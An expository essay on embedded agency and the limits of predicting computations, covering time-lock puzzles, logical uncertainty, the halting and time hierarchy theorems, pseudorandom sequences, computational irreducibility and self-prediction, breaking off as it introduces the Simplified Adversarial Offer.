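# Embedded agents and the problem of predicting computations, including their own

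## What is an embedded agent, and which computations must it predict?

An embedded agent is part of the environment it reasons about. The environment also computes the agent, because the same physics that moves everything else carries out the agent's thinking. People are embedded agents, and so is any robot or software at work in the world. The theory of embedded agency, which draws on logic, probability and decision theory, deals with a difficulty they all share. Much of what an embedded agent needs to know is the result of a long computation that it has no time to run, and sometimes that computation is its own.

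Suppose a program has one minute to choose between $40 in cash and a ticket. The ticket pays $100 if a second program outputs an odd number, and nothing if the output is even. The first program has the second program's complete code and input, but the second program takes a year to run.

Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, designed programs like the second one to seal a message until a certain amount of computing time has passed. The solver starts with a small number such as 2, squares it, divides by a large number n and keeps the remainder, then repeats this with the remainder, for t rounds in total. With n = 77 and t = 6, the successive values are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the output is 16, and the cash was the better choice. For a large enough n, Rivest and colleagues knew of no faster way to get the output than doing all t squarings in order.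 More computers hardly help, since each squaring needs the result of the one before.

In 1999 Rivest published a puzzle of this kind with t at roughly 80 trillion, according to MIT CSAIL's announcement *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*. Rivest (2019) reported in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* that a programmer named Bernard Fabrot reached the answer in April 2019 after computing for three years and three months, and that a second team finished in two months using programmable chips. At Fabrot's pace, a program that ran for a year would perform about 25 trillion squarings.

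Anyone who knows the two primes, p and q, that multiply to n can use a shortcut. They find the remainder when 2ᵗ is divided by (p − 1)(q − 1), then raise 2 to the power of that much smaller number. For 77 = 7 × 11, (p − 1)(q − 1) is 60, and 2⁶ = 64 leaves a remainder of 4, so they compute 2⁴ = 16, the same answer. This is how a puzzle's author can know the output on the first day. Every n has exactly one prime factorisation, so anyone who has n already has enough information to determine the primes and the output. The program with a minute to decide lacks only time. It can't avoid the problem by declining to form an opinion, because taking the cash is also a decision, and a good one only if the output is even, or likely enough to be.

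### Outside the world or inside it

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduces the subject with two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees only the screen and affects the game only through the controller. He can hold every game he might be playing in his head, so he can be unsure only about which one it is. He never has to think about himself, since he isn't in the game. Demski and Garrabrant call such an agent dualistic, meaning that it is outside its environment and interacts with it only through fixed inputs and outputs. Choosing is easy to define for Alexei because the game is a function from button presses to results, and he looks for the presses with the best result.

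The standard formal example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, which maximises expected reward over a mix of all computable environments (those that can be simulated by a program that always finishes), with simpler environments given more weight. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. Nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite the procedure AIXI uses to choose its actions.

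Emmy, the other character, lives inside the environment she is trying to change. Her choice is itself a fact about the world she is trying to understand, and only one of her possible actions will ever happen, so she has no function to feed her actions into. Demski and Garrabrant list four traits of agents like her: they lack well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of the same sort of parts as everything around them. These traits are connected. For example, if the world is big enough to hold a second robot with Emmy's code, her decision occurs in two places, and it is no longer obvious what counts as her output.

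Formal models capture embeddedness to different degrees. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) treats the agent as an automaton, a machine with inputs, outputs and an internal state, simulated by a larger computation. It uses Conway's Game of Life as an example of such an environment. The game is an endless grid of black and white cells, in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent there would be a finite patch of cells, always smaller than the grid, but it can still have well-defined inputs and outputs. The paper proves that when the agent's inputs are exactly the surrounding cells that affect its internal state, it is equivalent to an ordinary agent in a partly hidden world.

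In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) instead emphasise agents that hold beliefs about whole universes, themselves included, and so predict their own actions as well as what they will observe. The most idealised of these agents have unlimited computing power. An agent can therefore be part of the world it predicts without being short of time to compute, though Emmy has both problems.

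### What the agent has to predict

Some of the computations an embedded agent must predict are consequences of its own world-model. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a small agent may have a correct model of a big world. It could know the true physics and the starting conditions, but be able to work out only very roughly what follows from them. The Game of Life is an example. Its whole rule is that a black cell stays black if two or three of its neighbours are black, and a white cell turns black if exactly three are. But the colour of a single cell a thousand steps from now can depend on a square of 2,001 by 2,001 cells today, about four million of them, so someone can know the rule and the starting pattern perfectly and have no idea what colour that cell will be.

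Other agents are computations too. If the ticket depended on a rival firm's bidding software, the first program could have a copy of the code and still not know its output, as with the squarings. Predicting the rival would often be harder, because the rival is making predictions of its own. Meulemans and colleagues describe the regress in which each party predicts the other's prediction of it. If two programs each try to predict the other by running it, neither will ever finish.

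An embedded agent must also predict its own later thinking. Demski and Garrabrant mention that a person might plan a driving route before visiting a new city but leave the individual steps to their later self. The ticket program would face the same kind of question if someone offered it, for a fee, a year's delay before choosing. To judge the offer, it would need to roughly estimate how useful its later conclusions will be before it has reached them.

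The most awkward computation for an agent to predict is its own current choice. The first program's decision is the output of its own code on today's input. To compare the cash with the ticket, it has to consider what would follow from choosing each, although its code will choose only one. Any prediction it makes about its output also becomes part of the computation that produces that output.

### Facts to observe and facts to work out

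*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty using the example of a computer with an input wire and an output wire. An observer who knows which algorithm the computer runs may still not know the output because an unseen coin toss determined the input. This is empirical uncertainty, and removing it requires an observation, such as looking at the coin. An observer who also knows the input may not have had time to work out the output, which might be whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is even or odd. This is logical uncertainty, which concerns facts that definitions and axioms alone settle, such as what a given program outputs. More thinking could remove it without any new observation.

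Observation can also settle a logical question. Anyone who reads Fabrot's answer learns in a second what took him three years to compute. His uncertainty was still logical, because he could resolve it by computing, without observing anything more about the world. Most real cases combine logical and empirical uncertainty. A card player can't see the opponent's hand, and might be unsure of the best play even if every card were face up.

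The logical part is easy to overlook. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) opens with Alan Turing's remark that philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone to assuming that a mind presented with a fact immediately sees all of its consequences. Turing considered this assumption very useful but false. Standard probability theory relies on a version of it called logical omniscience, which says that a reasoner knows every consequence of what it believes. A logically omniscient program would already know whether the ticket is worth $100 or nothing.

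### Running time, proof, probability and utility

A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine carries out step by step, and its running time is the number of steps it takes before it stops. Longer inputs usually take more steps, so computer scientists usually measure how quickly the longest running time among inputs of a given length grows with that length (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Computational Complexity Theory*).

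A program runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. Schoolbook multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps, or a million for thousand-digit numbers. For the same n, a method that needed 2ⁿ steps would take a number of steps that is 302 digits long. Repeated squaring does not run in polynomial time, because each binary digit added to t, the number of squarings, doubles the work. Writing down a t of 80 trillion takes only 47 binary digits. This distinction between polynomial and slower programs is crude, and Aaronson grants that a program taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would in practice be much faster than one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Theorists keep it because it usually matches what is practical and hardly depends on the details of the machine.

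A formal theory consists of a precise language, some axioms and fixed rules of inference. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule, so a program can check it line by line. A common choice of theory is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms cover zero, the step from each whole number to the next, addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. Its sentences can also encode claims about programs, such as that a certain program outputs 16. Whenever a program stops with a given output, Peano arithmetic can prove that it does, because a proof can retrace the run step by step. Searching for a shorter proof may not save any work. Aaronson notes that if a computer searched for a proof among all 2ⁿ strings of n binary symbols, with n = 1,000, the universe would decay into black holes and radiation long before the computer finished.

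Probability in this literature mostly means degree of belief, which is traditionally measured by a price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes a betting analysis, in which a person's degree of belief in a claim is the price at which they would buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it isn't. So a reasoner whose fair price is 50 cents for a share that pays $1 if the output is odd gives that claim a probability of 50%. A reasoner's prices also have to be consistent with each other. If it pays 60 cents for a share in "odd" and another 60 cents for a share in "even", it spends $1.20 and gets $1 back, whatever the output is. A set of bets like this, which the reasoner accepts individually but which together guarantee it a loss, is called a Dutch book.

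Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a hypothesis h after evidence e comes in:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

P(h | e) is the probability of hypothesis h given evidence e. Suppose a box holds one of two programs, each with probability ½. One always outputs 1, and the other outputs 1 or 0 on the toss of a fair coin. The overall probability of a 1 is ¾, so seeing a 1 raises the probability that the box holds the first program to 1 × ½ ÷ ¾ = ⅔. The calculation requires P(e | h), the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, and Demski and Garrabrant stress that a reasoner who hasn't worked out what a hypothesis implies doesn't know this probability. If the second program instead output 1 or 0 according to whether a year of squarings ends in an odd number, its probability of outputting 1 would be either 0 or 1, and a reasoner who hadn't done the squarings wouldn't know which.

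Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and the standard rule of rational choice is to take the option with the highest expected utility. If utility is measured in dollars and "odd" has a probability of ½, the ticket's expected utility is ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50. The cash's is 40, so the program should take the ticket. If the probability were below 0.4, it should take the cash. Learning the output before choosing would be worth $20 to the program, because it would then collect $100 half the time and $40 the other half, an average of $70 instead of $50. These values depend on the probability of ½, and the expected-utility rule doesn't specify how to arrive at that probability.

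## Why can no program predict every long computation in advance?

The program with a minute to decide wouldn't need a probability for "odd" if it had a fast and reliable way to predict what other programs output. No such method works for every program. The proof is a diagonal argument, which constructs a program that does the opposite of whatever a supposed predictor outputs about it. The best-known diagonal argument about programs concerns a simpler question, whether a program ever stops.

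### The halting theorem

Some programs never stop. For example, a program that searches the positive whole numbers for a solution to aᵏ + bᵏ = cᵏ, with k greater than 2, will run forever, but mathematicians took about 350 years to prove that there is no solution. A program that could determine whether any other program stops would have settled the question without any mathematical insight.

The halting theorem, which goes back to Turing's work in the 1930s, rules out a program that can predict every long computation in advance. Suppose such a program, H, existed. Given the text of a program p and an input x, H always finishes and correctly outputs whether p "stops" or "runs forever" on x. We could then use H to write another program, D. Given the text of a program p, D uses H to find out whether p stops when given its own text as input. If H outputs "stops", D loops forever. If H outputs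 "runs forever", D stops.

Now the owner runs D on D's own text. If H outputs "stops" for this run, D loops forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D stops. H is wrong in both cases, so it can't predict every run correctly. The argument doesn't depend on how H works, so it applies to every candidate program.

An agent with a deadline needs to know whether it can get the answer before the computation finishes, which this theorem doesn't quite address. The year of squarings behind the $100 ticket, for example, will certainly stop, and anyone can learn the output by waiting.

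### Predictors that have to be fast

Suppose a predictor accepts any program and input whose run takes at most a year, and within a minute always correctly predicts whether the output will be odd or even. Anyone with a copy of the predictor can write a contrarian program. Given the text of a program p, the contrarian runs the predictor on p with p's own text as the input. If the prediction is "odd", the contrarian outputs 2, and if "even", it outputs 1.

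When the rival runs the contrarian on the contrarian's own text, the run takes a little over a minute. That is well within a year, so the predictor should be able to predict the output. But the contrarian outputs an even number if the prediction is "odd" and an odd number if it is "even", so the prediction is wrong. The predictor would still fail if the rival made the contrarian wait for most of a year before printing its result.

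The argument depends on the predictor being fast. If the predictor ran each program for up to a year, the contrarian would need more than a year, which would put it outside the set of programs the predictor is supposed to handle. The argument also depends on the predictor always answering. A predictor that is allowed to output "don't know" can be right whenever it answers, as long as it doesn't answer about the contrarian. An embedded agent can't rule out encountering such programs, because its prediction methods are part of the world and other programs may contain copies of them. Its own decision procedure certainly contains them, so predicting itself poses a special difficulty.

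### How much extra time is enough

In *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms*, Hartmanis and Stearns (1965) turned this idea into a general theorem about time limits. They studied endless sequences of 0s and 1s printed by Turing machines, which are idealised computers that use tapes divided into squares as memory. They called a sequence T-computable if some machine prints its first n digits within T(n) steps, for every n. If T(n) is n², for example, the machine has a million steps to print the first thousand digits.

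They first proved that no single time limit is long enough for every computable sequence. Their proof lists all the machines and times each one. If a machine misses a deadline, the proof replaces the rest of its output with 0s. The resulting list of sequences includes every sequence that a machine can print within the limit, and a program can compute any digit of any entry. A new program then prints the opposite of the first sequence's first digit, then the opposite of the second sequence's second digit, and so on. If the list began with 000…, 010… and 110…, the new sequence would begin with 101. The new sequence differs from every sequence on the list, so no machine can print it within the limit, although the new program computes it.

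The new program needs extra time because it has to simulate the others. A machine with a fixed number of tapes must imitate machines that may have many more, and Hartmanis and Stearns's method for doing this can turn T steps into roughly T². This gives their main result, now known as the time hierarchy theorem. It applies to increasing time limits T and U that a machine can count off as it runs, including all the usual ones, such as nᵏ and 2ⁿ. If T(n)²/U(n) gets arbitrarily close to 0 as n grows, some sequence is U-computable but not T-computable.

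With T(n) = n² and U(n) = n⁵, the ratio T(n)²/U(n) is 1/n. So there is a sequence that one program can print within n⁵ steps and that no program can print within n² steps. Hartmanis and Stearns proved that multiplying the time limit by a constant, or storing a finite number of answers in advance, doesn't let a machine print any new sequences. A program that keeps to the n² limit therefore gets infinitely many of this sequence's digits wrong.

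Hartmanis and Stearns suspected that the square was unnecessary. In 1966 Fred Hennie and Stearns found a faster simulation, which reduced T² to T × log T. The improved bound separates time limits that are very close together. The encyclopedia article *Time hierarchy theorem* gives the example of problems that a program can solve in n⁵⁰⁰⁰ steps but not in n⁴⁹⁹⁹.

### What the theorem does not show

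The theorem guarantees that every fast predictor fails on some computation, but it doesn't show that any everyday computation is unpredictable. Anyone with two minutes can predict the contrarian program, for example, by running the one-minute predictor and reversing its answer. Nor does the theorem show whether the result of the ticket program's year of squarings can be predicted in advance.

There is also no general method for telling which computations have a shortcut. Hartmanis and Stearns proved this using the halting theorem. Given a sequence that is not T-computable and any program M, one can write a new program that prints 0s while M runs and switches to the digits of the hard sequence if M stops. If M runs forever, the output is all 0s, which is trivial to compute. If M stops, the output is as hard as the original sequence, apart from a finite opening stretch. So a method that could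 always tell whether a program's output is T-computable could also tell whether M stops, which the halting theorem rules out.

### Shortcuts

Some very long computations have outputs that are easy to predict. Suppose a program starts from 0, adds 1 a trillion times and reports whether the total is odd or even. We can predict that it will report "even" without doing the additions, because a trillion is even.

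The digits of π are a less obvious case. Samora (2026), in *The Afterlife of Pi*, describes how the English schoolmaster William Shanks spent nearly two and a half years calculating 607 decimal places by hand, which he published in 1853. Each new digit cost him more work than the last, because he needed more terms of his formula and had to calculate each one more precisely. In 1997 David Bailey, Peter Borwein and Simon Plouffe published a formula that avoids this:

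π = the sum, over k = 0, 1, 2, …, of (1/16ᵏ) × (4/(8k + 1) − 2/(8k + 4) − 1/(8k + 5) − 1/(8k + 6))

The powers of 16 let a program find a digit in base 16 without knowing the earlier ones. To find the millionth digit, the program multiplies every term by 16⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹, which moves that digit to the first place after the point, and ignores the whole-number parts. For the first fraction in each of the early terms, it needs only the remainder when a large power of 16 is divided by 8k + 1, which it can find with about 20 squarings. It handles the other fractions the same way.

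This shortcut saves memory, and a thousand computers can share the work by taking a thousand terms each. The total work is still large, since there are about a million terms to add.

Repeated squaring is the opposite case. The work can't be shared, but anyone who knows the factors of n can skip nearly all of it. If n has 2,048 binary digits, the shortcut from the previous section replaces 80 trillion squarings with about 2,100. Rivest used the shortcut to set the 1999 puzzle, LCS35, and combined the final number with a short message so that only someone who had the number could read the message.

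Rivest meant the puzzle to last about 35 years, but Fabrot solved it on 15 April 2019, 15 years earlier than MIT had expected. Fabrot and the second team both used faster squaring than Rivest had allowed for, and neither used a shortcut. Rivest has since set a replacement, which MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* says is likely to take at least 15 years.

Nobody has proved that outsiders have to do all the squarings. In an article about the solution, Schmeh (2019) writes that the calculation has to be sequential only as far as anyone knows. Someone might find a fast way to factor n, or a way to skip steps without factoring it.

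### Proving that a particular computation is slow

Ruling out a shortcut for one particular computation requires proving that every possible method is slow, including methods nobody has thought of. This is usually much harder than building a contrarian program. The most famous unsolved case is the P versus NP problem, which asks whether a program can always find a solution quickly when it can check one quickly. Factoring is one problem where checking is quick, since it takes a single multiplication to check a proposed pair of factors. If P equals NP and the method for finding solutions is practical, anyone could factor n and skip the squarings.

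*Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that the P versus NP problem was still open in late November 2026 and that a proof of P = NP might not provide a method fast enough to use. The time hierarchy theorem can't settle the problem, because it compares programs of the same kind given different amounts of time.

Several related questions were settled in the autumn of 2026, some of them not as experts had expected. One concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n variables can each be set to true or false so as to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. Many results in computer science relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed c above 0. *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted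 it with a method whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n.

A shortcut like this can exist and still be useless to an agent. OpenAI published a similar method at almost the same time. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method amounts to trying every choice unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables or clauses, more than any computer could store.

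People have also been wrong to expect a shortcut. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers) takes about n³ steps, and many computer scientists were confident that the best methods would get close to n². Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI proved in November 2026 that the true exponent is exactly 9/4, which rules out the shortcut they expected.

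Diagonal arguments can contribute to such proofs. Also in November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved a 1970s conjecture by Leslie Valiant about the permanent, which is a sum of products of a matrix's entries. They showed that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate it grows faster than any polynomial. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) describes both proofs as a difficult compression step followed by a diagonal argument. He puts the chance that P and NP differ at 96%, but no one has proved that they do.

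Public knowledge may also lag behind what some people know. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), US security agencies announced on 2 December 2026 that AI companies had told them of discoveries that affect some encryption in current use but pose no immediate and widespread threat. An agent that knows of no shortcut for a computation therefore has some evidence, but usually no proof, that the computation will be hard to predict.

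### Sequences that nobody can predict better than chance

A program can be wrong infinitely often and still be right nearly all the time. In the sequence that Hartmanis and Stearns build for their main theorem, 0s fill the gaps between the digits that make each machine wrong. Depending on the time limits, those 0s can make up almost the whole sequence, so always guessing 0 would almost always be right. Justifying a probability of ½ therefore requires a stronger result than this theorem.

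Some computable sequences are pseudorandom, meaning that they are fully determined but no program running within a given time limit can predict them better than chance. The theory of such sequences is called resource-bounded randomness. Claus-Peter Schnorr laid much of its groundwork around 1971, and Jack Lutz and then Klaus Ambos-Spies and colleagues developed it in the 1990s.

Randomness can be defined in terms of betting. A bettor is a program that starts with $1 and, before each digit appears, stakes some part of its money on 0 or 1 at even odds. A sequence is random for a given time limit if no bettor that keeps to the limit can make its money grow without bound. This rules out even a small advantage, because a program that guessed 51% of the digits correctly could double its money about every 3,500 digits by staking 2% of it each time.

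To build such a sequence, we list all possible bettors and give each one a time limit for betting on each digit. Any bettor that misses the limit stakes nothing on that digit. The next digit is always the one that costs the bettors more money overall. Suppose two bettors have $1 each, and one stakes 60 cents on 1 while the other stakes 20 cents on 0. The next digit is 0, which leaves them with 40 cents and $1.20, so their total falls from $2 to $1.60. Because the odds are even, at every step at least one digit doesn't raise the total.

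The list of bettors is infinite, so the construction adds them one at a time and counts the first bettor's money at half its value, the second's at a quarter, the third's at an eighth and so on. The weighted total starts at no more than $1 and never rises. The tenth bettor's money counts for 1/1,024 of its value, so it can never multiply its money by more than 1,024 after it joins. Every other bettor has a similar limit. This diagonal argument works against all the bettors at once and needs no unproved assumptions.

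The same construction works against all polynomial-time bettors at once if the list contains every program paired with every polynomial time limit. The resulting sequence must take longer than polynomial time to compute, because otherwise a bettor could compute each digit and bet everything on it. A sequence that takes some higher power of n to compute is enough against bettors with a fixed time limit such as n².

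*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) uses a weaker definition. A sequence of 0s and 1s with mean ½ meets it if no fast program can pick out, in advance, an infinite set of positions where the average differs from ½. The sequence 010101… fails because picking every second digit gives only 1s. Oesterheld and colleagues note that this definition is generally considered quite weak. Jean Ville showed in 1939 that a sequence can pass tests of this kind even if every initial stretch of it contains at least as many 1s as 0s, a pattern that a bettor could exploit.

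Cryptographers use pseudorandom generators, which quickly turn a short secret number into a long stream of digits that should look like coin tosses to anyone without the secret. No one has proved that such a generator can be secure against every polynomial-time program. A proof would show that P and NP differ, because if they were equal, a fast program could work backwards from the stream to a matching secret.

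### Are the digits of π pseudorandom?

Writers on logical uncertainty often use distant digits of π as an example of something determined but unpredictable. This unpredictability is a belief about π that the theorem on pseudorandom sequences doesn't prove. The claim also needs a limit on the predictor's running time, because a program can compute the nth digit, and so predict it perfectly, in time polynomial in n.

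The belief is therefore about programs with much less time. For instance, a program might have to guess the binary digit at position 2ᵗ in a number of steps polynomial in t, such as t³. When t is 100, the position is a 31-digit number, but t³ is only a million steps. Oesterheld and colleagues wrote in 2023 that, as far as they knew, it was an open question whether anyone could guess the nth digit better than chance in fewer than about n steps.

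Counting how often each digit of pi appears can't show whether the digits are predictable. Samora recounts that Augustus De Morgan noticed only 44 sevens among the 607 decimal places Shanks had calculated, where about 61 would be expected. If the digits were random, there would be roughly one chance in ten that at least one of the ten digits would be that rare. Shanks had also made a mistake that spoiled his results from the 528th place on. Even perfectly balanced counts would not make the digits unpredictable. The number 0.123456789101112…, which lists the whole numbers in order, is easy to predict, even though in the long run it contains every digit, and every block of digits, as often as a random sequence would.

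Programs can find distant digits of π with very little memory. A proof that these digits are unpredictable would therefore show that some computations need little memory but a great deal of time. The article *Time hierarchy theorem* notes that hierarchy theorems provide no way to relate time and memory like this.

### Computational irreducibility

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Stephen Wolfram called a process computationally irreducible if there is no faster way to find out what it will do than running it step by step. He argued that most processes whose behaviour isn't obviously simple are irreducible, in nature as well as in computers. In *Endless Forms Most Beautiful and Most Wonderful* (2026), he applies the idea to biological evolution.

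His favourite example is Rule 30, which starts with one black cell in the middle of a row of white cells. The colour of each cell in the next row depends on three cells in the row above (upper left, directly above and upper right). The new cell is black if the upper-left cell is black and the other two are white, or if the upper-left cell is white and at least one of the other two is black. Writing 1 for black, the first three rows are 1, 111 and 11001. The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and passes the standard tests of randomness.

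Read literally, Wolfram's definition would hardly apply to anything. Hartmanis and Stearns proved that a machine with a larger set of symbols can do two steps of another machine's work in one, so some machine can nearly always do the same computation faster by a constant factor. Irreducibility makes more sense as a claim about how the work grows. Wolfram has offered a prize for settling whether finding the nth colour in Rule 30's middle column always takes work at least proportional to n. Running the rule directly means updating about n² cells, so a much faster method could exist even if the answer is yes.

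According to *Rule 30*, on the website Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler, nobody had proved even that the column never starts repeating as of October 2026. If it did repeat, someone who knew the repeating part could find the colour of a distant cell with one division and a lookup. A proof that the column is irreducible would therefore have to rule out repetition.

The time hierarchy theorem supports part of Wolfram's view, since it proves that some sequences take a long time to compute by any method. The claim that most complicated-looking processes are like this remains a conjecture. The main evidence for it is that people have looked for shortcuts to systems such as Rule 30 for decades and found none. This evidence is reasonable but not conclusive. The successive remainders in the LCS35 puzzle would look just as patternless to an outsider, yet Rivest could compute the last one without working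 through the rest.

Even an irreducible process can have predictable features. For example, the left side of Rule 30's pattern settles into regular stripes, so many of its cells are easy to predict. An agent often needs to know only one fact about a computation. If the program behind the $100 ticket finished by doubling a whole number, its output would be even and the ticket would be worthless, however hard that number was to predict.

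## What goes wrong when a reasoner tries to predict itself?

A complete model of an embedded agent's world would have to include the agent. Demski and Garrabrant regard this as a basic obstacle because "an agent can't fit inside its own head." To model its environment in every detail, the agent would need a self-model as big as itself.

An agent can't contain a complete model of itself if that model is an exact record of its current state. A robot with a trillion bits of memory has no room for an uncompressed copy of all trillion bits plus anything else. But it can easily store its own source code, which usually takes up only a small part of its memory. The code, the robot's starting data and its inputs together determine everything the robot will do.

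### How a program can contain its own source code

It might seem that source code can't include a copy of itself, because the copy would have to include another copy, and so on without end. The solution is to store one piece of text and use it twice, as in this instruction:

> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

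Anyone who follows the instruction writes out the instruction word for word. Programmers call a program that prints its own text a quine, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine.

The logician Stephen Kleene published a more general result, the recursion theorem, in 1938. It states that if a procedure f always finishes and turns the text of one program into the text of another, then some program e does exactly what f(e) does. According to *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013), Kleene's proof in essence constructs a self-reproducing program.

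To find e, let S(t) be the text of a program that runs t on its own text. Let B be a program that takes a text t, computes f(S(t)) and runs the result. Then e is S(B). Running e means running B on B's own text, so B computes f(S(B)), which is f(e), and runs it.

If f turns each text x into the program "print x", then e is a quine, as *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. If f instead turns x into a program that does some other calculation with x, then e does that calculation with its own source code. So any program can start by obtaining its own complete code. *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (2016) uses the theorem to prove that a deterministic system able to run any program can contain a complete theory of itself. It also distinguishes determinism from predictability, and an agent with a perfect description of itself may still not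 know what it will do.

### Why self-simulation comes too late

Suppose a program obtains its own code, simulates its own run to the end, and then prints the simulated output. This program will never print anything. It has to wait for the simulated copy to print, that copy has to wait for the copy it simulates, and so on. A faster computer wouldn't help, because every copy would still be waiting for another one.

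This regress affects only programs that simulate themselves in full. A program can, for example, predict that it will print 7 and then print 7.

*Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) uses the regress to argue that no computer inside a universe can simulate that universe. But Wolpert's *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis* (2024) proves that such a simulation is mathematically possible. Wolpert models a universe as a computer plus everything else, changing in discrete steps according to computable laws, and assumes that the computer can run any program. Using the recursion theorem, he shows that for any future time there is a program that is certain to stop and output the complete state of the universe at that time, including the state of the computer itself.

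But the simulation always finishes after the time it describes. If the computer already had the finished output in its memory at that time, the memory would have to contain a full description of itself plus at least one more bit for the rest of the universe, which is impossible for a finite memory. In one of Wolpert's examples, the computer records the state of its surroundings and then does nothing but count until the chosen time. It works out what the universe was like at that moment only afterwards, and its own state is easy to reconstruct because it was only counting. Wolpert discusses this example under the heading of cheating, and it shows how little his result helps an agent with a decision to make, since the agent could reconstruct its own past in full but couldn't use the same method to predict its future.

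### An agent that its environment simulates

In the model by Lewandowski and colleagues, a larger computation such as the Game of Life simulates the agent. The agent's internal state is a finite group of cells. This state and the current input determine the agent's output and next internal state.

If an agent's internal state occupies n cells of two possible colours, it can take at most 2ⁿ forms. With an unchanging input, the agent must return to an earlier state within 2ⁿ steps and then repeat itself forever. An agent with ten cells therefore can't produce a pattern that takes more than 1,024 steps to repeat, but the environment can. The environment may also need several steps to simulate one step of the agent, so the agent generally can't follow events as fast as they happen.

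An agent that predicts itself has to split its limited capacity between behaving and predicting. Lewandowski and colleagues define a quantity called interactivity to measure how well it does both. They take the length of the shortest program that outputs the agent's future behaviour, and subtract the length of the shortest program that does so when given its past behaviour. Interactivity is high if the future behaviour is complicated but can be predicted from the past. They prove that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity, and that agents with more capacity can reach higher interactivity.

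Lewandowski and colleagues also ran an experiment in which an agent observed only its own actions. A neural network chose the actions while another part of the agent learned to predict them. The researchers trained the network to choose actions that the predictor would get right if it kept learning, but not if it stopped. Networks with only linear layers continued to do this, and deeper ones did better. Networks with a standard nonlinear element failed, and their actions showed no predictable structure. All the networks were small, with at most four layers, and the researchers suggest that unstable training may explain part of the difference.

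### Predictions that defeat themselves

Even unlimited time and memory would not make every prediction possible. In 1950 Karl Popper argued that a machine can't fully predict its own future, even in a deterministic world. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) reviews his three arguments and the debate that followed. Two concern the machine's limited ability to describe itself, and the third relies on Kurt Gödel's work on unprovable sentences. In the third, Popper suggested that a computer can't predict whether it will later be able to answer a certain question about the consistency of its own information. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a better machine could reject mathematical questions with an error message, and could easily predict that response.

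From 1960 onwards, Donald MacKay argued that a person's choice remains "logically indeterminate" until they make it, even if physics determines the outcome. In his view, a prediction of the choice is true only if it would hold whether or not the person heard it and believed it. Rummens and Cuypers find this notion of truth implausible. Hearing a prediction is a physical event that can affect what the person does next, so they see no reason why the truth about the choice should be independent of whether the person hears a prediction.

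In a simple version of the problem, a predictor must write 0 or 1 on a slip of paper to predict how someone will vote in a referendum. The voter reads the slip and always votes the opposite way. If P is the prediction and A is the vote, a correct prediction requires P = A, but the voter ensures that A = not-P. The predictor would therefore need P = not-P, which has no solution.

The contrarian program in the previous section had to run its predictor, so it could only defeat predictors that were fast enough. The voter only has to read a slip of paper, so it can defeat a predictor with any amount of computing power. More knowledge doesn't help the predictor either. Suppose it always writes 0 when it can't find a solution. The predictor can then work out that the vote will be 1. But if it wrote 1, the voter would vote 0.

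An observer outside the universe could predict the vote. Rummens and Cuypers conclude that determinism guarantees predictability only from the outside. When the predictor is part of the universe, the laws of nature determine both the number on the slip and the vote, and nothing guarantees that the two will match.

David Lewis and J. S. Richardson objected in 1966 that the result depends on whether the predictor or the voter calculates faster. Rummens and Cuypers answer this by setting a deadline for the prediction, early enough that the voter has time to react. They accept that many embedded predictions succeed. For example, an astronomer can predict Jupiter's position because the calculation has almost no effect on Jupiter. And if the voter always did what the slip predicted, either prediction would come true.

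### The Simplified Adversarial Offer

A logically omniscient agent that knows its own code doesn't need to read a prediction of its choice, because it already knows what the code will output. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this can lead to a contradiction, using a problem they call the Simplified Adversarial Offer. The agent has two options:

- a₀ pays ½ for certain.
- a₁ pays 1 if the agent's program chooses a₀ when it runs on this problem, and 0 otherwise.

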